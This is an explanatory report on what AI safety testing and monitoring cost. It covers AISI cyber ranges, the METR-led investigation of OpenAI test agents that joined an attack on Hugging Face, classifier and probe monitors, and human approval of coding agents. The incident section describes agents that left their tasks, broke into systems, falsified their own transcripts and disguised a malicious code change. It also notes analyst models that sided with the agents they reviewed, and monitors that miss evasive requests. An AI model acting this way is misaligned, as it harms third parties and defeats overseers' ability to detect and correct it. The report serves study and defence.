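AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If the five months of work took the equivalent of three people paid $150,000 a year each, labor alone cost about $190,000, 28 times the cost of the successful runs.

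Zero Energy can still show how quickly and cheaply a model succeeds, and AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other companies' models on it. AISI could also correct the setup error or add active defenders, which would probably cost less than building a new range. But once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't show whether the next version is more dangerous.

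Models soon completed the institute's earlier ranges as well. In February 2026 the best model had completed at most 22 steps of The Last Ones, and in April Mythos Preview finished it. On Cooling Tower, a seven-step range that simulates an industrial control system, the best models in February averaged fewer than two steps. The later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. If building a range takes five months, AISI has to start on the next one before it knows how models will do on the current one.

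The narrower tasks are also becoming too easy for models. To estimate a time horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough that models fail some of them. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit partly to be able to compare models, while acknowledging that this understates what they can do. For the same reason, the 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is a rough estimate. As with METR's tasks, the remedy is to build longer ones.

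AISI has had more success in reducing the number of runs. Its free tool optstop stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% with little effect on scores. The reduction depends on how many runs the evaluator planned, and AISI says it may be smaller when fewer are planned. The tests also used public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and writing tasks, which are much shorter than an attack on a range. Optstop can't determine whether each run had enough tokens, and it doesn't reduce the cost of building a range.

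### Why waiting for cheaper tests is risky

The low price of a successful run helps attackers as well as evaluators. Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, discussed this problem in a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Models do better when people spend more on running them, so finding out early what a new model can do is expensive. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year. The price of reaching the same score then falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Evaluators who wait for the test to become cheap therefore learn about an ability when many other people can afford to use it.

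Suppose that a new ability first costs $10,000 per successful run and that a careful test takes 100 runs, or $1 million. An evaluator with only $10,000 has to wait until a run costs $100. If prices fall by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is

log 100 / log r

The wait is about 25 months at Cottier's slowest rate, r = 9, and about 8 months at the fastest, r = 900. After that, anyone with $100 and access to a suitable model can use the ability, which a criminal group with $10,000 could have used from the start.

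AISI's figures support the estimate of millions of dollars. Running each of its 71 narrow tasks five times with a limit of 50 million tokens would use up to 17.75 billion tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, the tests would cost up to about $41,000 per model, or about $2,000 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Testing 25 model versions in a year with the larger limit would cost up to about $1 million, not counting ranges or staff.

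Cottier's rate of decline is less certain for agents. The main example in the talk is the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of science questions, which take models far less text to answer than attacking a network does. Cottier also said it was unclear whether prices would keep falling so fast. On Zero Energy, the median cost of success fell by a factor of 2.6 from GPT-6 Astra to its successor. This is consistent with falling prices, but two models from one company on one range are too few to establish a yearly rate. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for tasks they could solve. They found no clear improvement on the other two, though the price of a given result can still fall there if tokens become cheaper.

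Zero Energy also differs from Cottier's account because the first two models to solve it did so for a few hundred dollars a run, so there was no long period in which only a rich evaluator could have detected the ability. AISI needed access to the models without their safeguards and a suitable range that was ready in time. Those safeguards also keep the public from carrying out a $168 attack, at least until someone releases an equally capable model without them.

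For abilities that do start out expensive, AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. If the forecasts were reliable, an evaluator with little money would not have to wait for prices to fall. But a forecast based on earlier models could miss an ability that only the newest model has. Most methods of predicting scores on question-and-answer tests similarly did worse on unusually strong models.

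## Investigating the Hugging Face incident with AI analysts

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, about 700 agents abandoned their assigned tasks and joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but had begun messaging one another.

Investigating an incident requires no new test tasks, because the agents have already acted, so the cost comes from reading the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than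 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also donated API credits for the analysis. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, ten times the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's main round of tests.

An agreement of July 29 limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to the misbehavior.

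### What reading by hand would have taken

A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 50 hours to read that much, so 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Semafor compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels, about the same number of words. The true total is probably higher, since many transcripts were several million tokens long. They were also hard to read, because messages between agents were often strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding record.

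If the three investigators had each read for 12 hours a day, they would have finished about four transcripts in six days. Reading all the transcripts in that time would have taken about 900 people, and OpenAI would have had to show confidential records to every one of them. At $119 an hour, the salary rate used in TasteVal, the work would have cost about $7.7 million, or 19 times the value of the credits.

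A human team would search for keywords and read samples rather than every word. A sample of a few dozen transcripts can show whether a behavior is common, but it would probably miss something that only five or ten agents did, and in an investigation of misconduct the rare cases may be the important ones. The arithmetic supports the judgment of Wijk and colleagues that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

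### How the AI analysts worked

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. An investigator would ask one of these AI analysts a question, and the analyst often divided the work among sub-agents, which could start their own sub-agents. The analysts returned written conclusions and a small number of passages for a person to inspect.

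The most systematic part of the work was a set of twelve sweeps, each of which searched all the transcripts for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents without any clear benefit to the helper's own task. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in stretches short enough to process at once. For each stretch, it listed the entries that showed the behavior, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest. Sometimes it had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. Finally, it reported how common the behavior was and described the most notable cases.

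Each of the twelve sweeps processed every transcript, for a total of 78 billion tokens if the transcripts averaged five million. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators 40 million tokens a minute, at which the sweeps would have taken more than 32 hours. By the last visit OpenAI had raised the limit to 400 million, which cuts the time to a little over three hours. OpenAI also had to switch off safeguards that interfered when GPT-5.6 Sol read about hacking, a change that Wijk and colleagues call crucial. Without an agreement with OpenAI, an outsider with $400,000 might have been unable to pay for this work.

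The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than 30 hours just to read them, and the three investigators ran out of time. More credits would have given them even more to read. The investigators made little use of the sweeps on large joint projects and on how agents organized themselves into teams. For the sweep on evading security checks, they used examples from an earlier version that covered fewer transcripts.

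The investigators could check some of the work against known answers. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so AI analysts helped write a program that estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The investigators hid known times one by one and compared them with the program's estimates. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to cluster, so the test is less informative about stretches with few of them. The investigators could still measure how reliable the program was, but they had no comparable measure for an analyst's account of why an agent joined the attack.

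### Errors and borrowed viewpoints

Several of the analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An analyst told to look for anything interesting made many claims that turned out to be unsupported when checked, although it also found real examples of conflict between agents. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain in their results.

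The sweeps returned false positives and also missed real cases. One sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. With so few results, people could check them all. Missed cases are harder to deal with, as the search for falsified records shows. Some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, which an early sweep for deception did not detect. A later sweep designed for the purpose led investigators to at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total, but it missed several known cases, including the agent that had set up the main message board. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

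Numbers from a sweep also depend on how strictly the model applies a definition. By one count, at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier counts were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included other kinds of tampering.

Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analyst, running the same model, to review the case. It moved the account further from the truth by suggesting that the first analyst may have overstated how worrying the behavior was, because other agents had approved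 the change.

Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. But they warn that, throughout the investigation, this habit may have made the agents look better-intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. The report drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators got somewhat better results at OpenAI by rewriting their instructions to the AI analysts, but they still believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

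### An analyst that took part in the attack

Roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used as their analyst. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues write that their method gave no protection if the analysts were deceiving them. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to cover for them. The investigators did not notice it lying but were not confident they would have.

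This weakness affects some findings much more than others. A person can check a report that an agent did something in a few minutes, by reading the passage the analyst points to, but can confirm that agents hardly ever did something only by reading the transcripts. One of the most reassuring findings is of the second kind. The sweeps found that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from humans, as opposed to automated checks. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and the company's own search for severe deception, which was still under way, had found nothing notable.

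Checking such a finding by hand would cost more than the AI analysis did. To be 95% confident that the analysts had missed a serious case in fewer than 1% of the 1,300 transcripts, the investigators would have to read about 270 randomly chosen transcripts in full and find no missed serious cases. At 50 hours each, that would take 13,500 hours and cost about $1.6 million at the salary rate used above. Using a model that had no part in the incident for the second reading would cost less, though it might make some of the same errors as the first model. If another company made that model, OpenAI would also have to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

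Readers of the report raised the same objection. In the comments on LessWrong's copy, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter called the use of this model "laughably unacceptable" if models really are scheming together, but allowed that it might be fine for now. That seems fair, because the agents in this incident wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and hacking, and a careless but honest analyst could find much of it. The method would be far less useful against agents that hid their intentions, particularly if the analyst shared those intentions.

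### How much of the evidence the investigators had

OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice. The conclusions they could establish changed a good deal from one visit to the next.

| Visit | Transcripts | Tokens per minute | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | about 80, later about 285 | 40 million | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | about 285 | 180 million | Types of message mapped, sophistication of the coordination unclear |
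| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | 400 million | Main projects pieced together, falsified records discovered |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents whose part in the attack looked different. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message archive, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three were in the transcripts they had. OpenAI did the same check with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, which meant the investigators had worked without most of the evidence for two visits.

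For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to an agent in the set. They could not trace the remaining one. One miss in 100 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with nearly 5% of the messages coming from agents outside the set. Most transcripts also lacked some stretches of activity, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

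Any outside investigator could use this check, which needs only a sample of 100 and a second record to compare with the first. OpenAI supplied both records, so the check would not have detected consistent edits to both. It did show that the selection was incomplete, and OpenAI responded by providing a better one. The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data on August 3, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, saying that assembling everything they had asked for would take substantial additional time.

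The investigators could not use the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, nobody could rerun the agents with one condition changed to see whether they still misbehaved, which is another of the criticisms made on LessWrong. The lack of reruns matters most for judging whether the test contributed to the misbehavior. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues argue from the transcripts that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Giving the same model only solvable tasks would have tested that explanation directly.

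### Who set the terms

*METR DFIR Role*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects to the whole arrangement because OpenAI defined the period under investigation, assembled the data, supplied the credits, provided the workplace, could remove material from the report and added one of the seven questions. It also complains that policymakers "received a claim and no artifact to replay", meaning nobody else can repeat the analysis.

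METR's account confirms most of these facts. The period under investigation ran from June 26 to July 13, which left out unauthorized message boards that agents had been using in training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's response. The investigators could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, both of which METR had said such an investigation could cover.

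OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to the company contained over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, where some of the others are paraphrased. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They write that it had not, except where noted in the report. Readers have to take their word for this, but if the statement were false and someone later released the material, it would be awkward for OpenAI.

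The objection about assembling the data is strongest for the first two visits. The final set came from a search that the investigators understood and had tested for completeness. The objection about repeating the analysis still stands, and it matters in practice because the incident soon came before lawmakers. Five weeks after the report came out, METR's president discussed the incident at a Senate subcommittee hearing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators had no independent way to check METR's analysis against the transcripts.

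METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They praise OpenAI for answering questions freely and sharing more data when they asked. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work.

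### The cost of OpenAI's own review

OpenAI spent far more on its own investigation than on the outsiders' credits. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early August the company had used 3 million hours of GPU time and examined over 7 billion logs. It too used AI agents to read them. Running about 6,000 GPUs continuously for three weeks would take the same amount of GPU time.

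Three experts on AI infrastructure told Forlini that this much computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and most likely about $7 million. That works out to a tenth of a cent per log. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, since it could have taken the computing from its research budget and delayed research instead. One of its engineers said at the time that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

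An outsider would have paid much more for the same work. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earned a 70% margin on computing in late 2025. If that margin covers this kind of use and has not changed, computing that costs OpenAI $7 million would sell for about $23 million, and the $400,000 in credits would have cost the company about $120,000 to provide.

The two investigations had different aims, so the gap in cost does not show that METR was more efficient than OpenAI. OpenAI had to find out how far its agents had gone, and by July 28 it had identified four other services that they had breached. The outside investigators started from records that OpenAI had already located, and they studied only the behavior of agents linked to one message board. Without OpenAI's help, they would also have had to pay to find the records.

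Even within that narrow scope, a longer study would be expensive. The six days used $400,000 in credits, or about $67,000 a day, and two months at that rate would use about $4 million. METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, could have paid for the six days itself, but it could hardly pay for a two-month study of every serious incident and still do its other work.

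Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, questioned why the review had to wait for an incident. He told Forlini that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". The attack ran for days while the agents discussed it in writing. A system that read their messages as they appeared would have had many chances to raise an alarm, but it would also have had to read the records of every agent that was doing nothing wrong.

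## Monitoring live traffic with classifiers and probes

The cost of constant checking of the kind Delangue suggested grows with every use of the model, whereas a company can rely on the results of a test for months. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running its models. A monitor that adds 24% to that costs $240 million a year, and one that adds 1% costs $10 million. With a monitoring budget of $10 million, the company could check about 4% of its traffic with the first monitor or all of it with the second.

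Monitoring a 4% sample does little to stop individual harmful runs, because the monitor never checks the other 96%. If ten runs in a million are harmful, the sample has about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a second AI model that reads the exchange between the user and the first model. Software gives the second model the text and instructions defining what counts as harmful, then blocks or allows the exchange based on its classification. The company can change its policy by rewriting the instructions. But the second model has to process the same text as the first, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost.

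A trained classifier is usually a smaller model that does only this job. Anthropic built its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what its models may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. AI models wrote examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trained small models to tell them apart. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the company chooses the score at which to block. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful exchanges but raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor wrongly flags.

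A probe doesn't read the text at all. As a model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To find w and b, researchers run the model on examples labeled harmful or harmless, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels.

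The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the final sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B on the same token takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A probe scores every token, and its developers have to choose how to combine the scores. A single token can score high by chance, so Anthropic trains its probe on averages over 16 tokens. But averaging over too much text hides real harm, because one harmful request barely changes the average of a very long document. In Google's tests, a simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe, which uses the highest ten-token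 average, missed 3%. They trained it only on short prompts. Training on long ones as well cost 22 times as much.

### Why two stages cost less than one

A company can run a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. If c1 is the cost of the cheap monitor per exchange, c2 is the cost of the expensive one and f is the share of exchanges flagged, then

cost per exchange = c1 + f × c2

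Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* and assume that harmful exchanges are too rare to affect f. Their second-stage classifier was as large as the main model, so running it on every exchange would double the computation. Adding a probe as the first stage cut the computation for monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

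The formula also explains most of the savings in Anthropic's 2026 system. In an intermediate design, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic. With c2 set to 1, the total cost was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe, which brought c1 close to zero, and the flagged share fell to 5.5%. This reduced the total cost to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

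| System | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages without a probe | 28% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final 2026 version, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a fortyfold cost reduction, but they compare the final version with a design that cost 150% as much as the 2025 classifiers. Compared with the 2025 classifiers themselves, the reduction is about 29-fold, to 3.5% of their cost. Those classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they protected, so the final version adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* rounds this to 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same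 classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Some of the saving came from ordinary engineering, since a newer, better-optimized classifier cut costs threefold before Anthropic added a cheaper first stage.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports (from 0.38% to 0.05%). The 0.38% figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Compared with the table's figure of 0.073% for the 2025 design, the drop is only about a third.

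It is also unclear whether the final version is harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. With only one finding, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts at the 95% confidence level, above the 0.019 per 1,000 observed for the 2025 design. The tests do suggest that Anthropic greatly reduced the computation needed for monitoring without making the monitoring much weaker.

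### Google's probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The table compares the researchers' preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model they instructed to act as a monitor.

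| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short harmful request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses a harmful request in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses a harmful conversation of several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses a request designed to evade monitors | 42.5% | 20.7% |
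| Weighted error over all the tests | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Its weighted error is nearly as low as Flash's, but the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a product whose users are nearly all harmless. It also means a monitor can have a weighted error below 3% and still miss two in five of the requests designed to evade it.

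Using both gave the best results. The probe classifies the clear cases in either direction, and only the uncertain ones go to Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. With c1 close to zero, that means sending Flash about 2% of the prompts. Reaching the lowest error required sending more, and Kramár and colleagues give the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The margins of error overlap, so the combination may not be more accurate than Flash, but it is far cheaper. Google has since deployed probes of this kind on Gemini.

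Outsiders can't take advantage of these prices. A probe needs the model's activations, which Google and Anthropic don't give to customers, and measuring its false-alarm rate takes a large sample of real traffic. A university could build a probe for an open model with little money, but it couldn't check Google's figures without Google's help, however much it spent.

### What false alarms cost

Even a very cheap monitor can be expensive to use if people have to review its alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 1,670 hours a day, full-time work for more than 200 people. At TasteVal's salary rate of $119 an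 hour, this would cost about $199,000 a day, or $72 million a year.

Removing false alarms before a person sees them would improve these numbers, while catching all ten harmful runs would hardly change them. If a second stage clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the true ones, about 109 alarms remain. Reviewing those takes 18 hours and costs about $2,200 a day.

The second stage costs little by comparison. An average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has about 115,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a model could read the 10,009 flagged runs for about $2,300 a day. This would save nearly $200,000 in human review. Having the same model read all million runs would cost $230,000.

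In practice, a second stage also dismisses some true alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measurements from a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, an AI model decides whether the agent may take an action that would otherwise need the user's approval. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

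Across 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full system blocked 0.4%. The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the example, a second stage like this would leave nearly 480 alarms a day, which would take about 80 hours to review, and would let through one more harmful run.

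In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent took a step that could overwrite earlier work.

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the monitor reads the record, so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something. When Anthropic left the messages in, the monitor did worse at catching dangerous actions. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation had no such protection, and they tended to side with the agents they reviewed. However, removing the messages also means that Anthropic's monitor can't detect a bad intention that appears only in the agent's reasoning.

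A company can avoid most human review by letting the monitor block things automatically, but users then have to deal with the false alarms. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refuse 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 in a million, and nobody has to review those refusals. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user. Blocking works less well when the company needs to know what happened, because somebody still has to investigate the real cases.

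### Finding patterns nobody has defined

Classifiers and probes find only the kinds of harm they were trained to find. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to look for patterns without a predefined list.

In Clio, a model first summarizes some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, without private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups summaries whose numbers are close. A model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. Finally, a model removes any group whose description contains private information. Analysts see the descriptions but not the conversations.

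A run on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. If a person took one minute to read and sort each one, the work would take about 1,670 hours and cost nearly $200,000 at TasteVal's salary rate.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones. The test also covered only sorting by topic, which is easier than recognizing misuse.

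Clio has nevertheless caught misuse that a monitor reading one conversation at a time would miss. It revealed a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also uses it to watch for unexpected behavior after a launch and to find topics where its classifiers flag too much or too little.

Clio's privacy protections make it a poor tool for finding rare events. It discards groups with too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum, so ten harmful runs in a million would probably be missing from that output. The 2024 results also left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through Anthropic's API, its interface for software developers. Anthropic has since published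 a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, so this kind of research now covers agents too.

### How people oversee agents in practice

The usual alternative to an automated monitor is to have the user approve what the agent does. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

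Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous approval request. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The auto mode monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, while the monitor's block rate did not change.

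This evidence comes from Anthropic and favors its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Because the comparison covers only dangerous commands, it doesn't show how often people or the monitor would have stopped harmless ones. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

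Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. An AI model graded the harm.

Human approval looks cheap only when people do it quickly. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 100 requests a day uses about 17 minutes, which costs $33 at TasteVal's rate. Spending a minute on each would cost nearly $200 a day per developer, far more than most companies would pay to check mostly harmless commands.

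Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off approvals or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Experienced users do so more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so users who stop approving each step may still be paying attention.

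*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes in more detail what that attention involves, based on interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. Agent-written code was hard to review, so some developers took shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Nearly all 17 were experienced programmers, and the researchers expect less experienced users to find oversight harder.

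In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that relying on agents gradually erodes the skills people need to supervise them. They want developers to build in pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate reviewers and give them practice doing the work themselves. The decline during Anthropic's test sessions fits their account of fatigue, but it is not evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Their evidence for that loss comes largely from research into other kinds of automation and AI use.

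These findings also matter for law, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach is a poor fit for agents, which are meant to work largely without people.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that human attention is more useful for a few important decisions than for hundreds of small ones, although a plan may also give users more to disagree with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

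## Automated audits of model behavior with Petri and Bloom

Monitoring catches bad behavior only after people have started using a model. To find out before release whether a model would deceive a customer or sabotage a project, an evaluator has to put it in a situation where it could. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as a much harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do.

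Testing models in these situations by hand is slow because researchers have to write a fictional company's emails and documents, program its tools, run the model and read the transcripts. In an automated audit, AI models do most of this work. Anthropic released a free tool for such audits, Petri, in October 2025 and a second one, Bloom, in December. Petri searches for problems across many kinds of behavior, while Bloom measures how often a model shows one behavior the researcher chooses. Petri's third version, which came out in May 2026, includes Bloom. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, at the same time.

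### From an instruction to a score

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of measuring delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's fantastical beliefs, such as a belief in telepathic communication with a pet, instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. A researcher describes the behavior in a sentence or two and can add sample transcripts. The tool then works through four stages.

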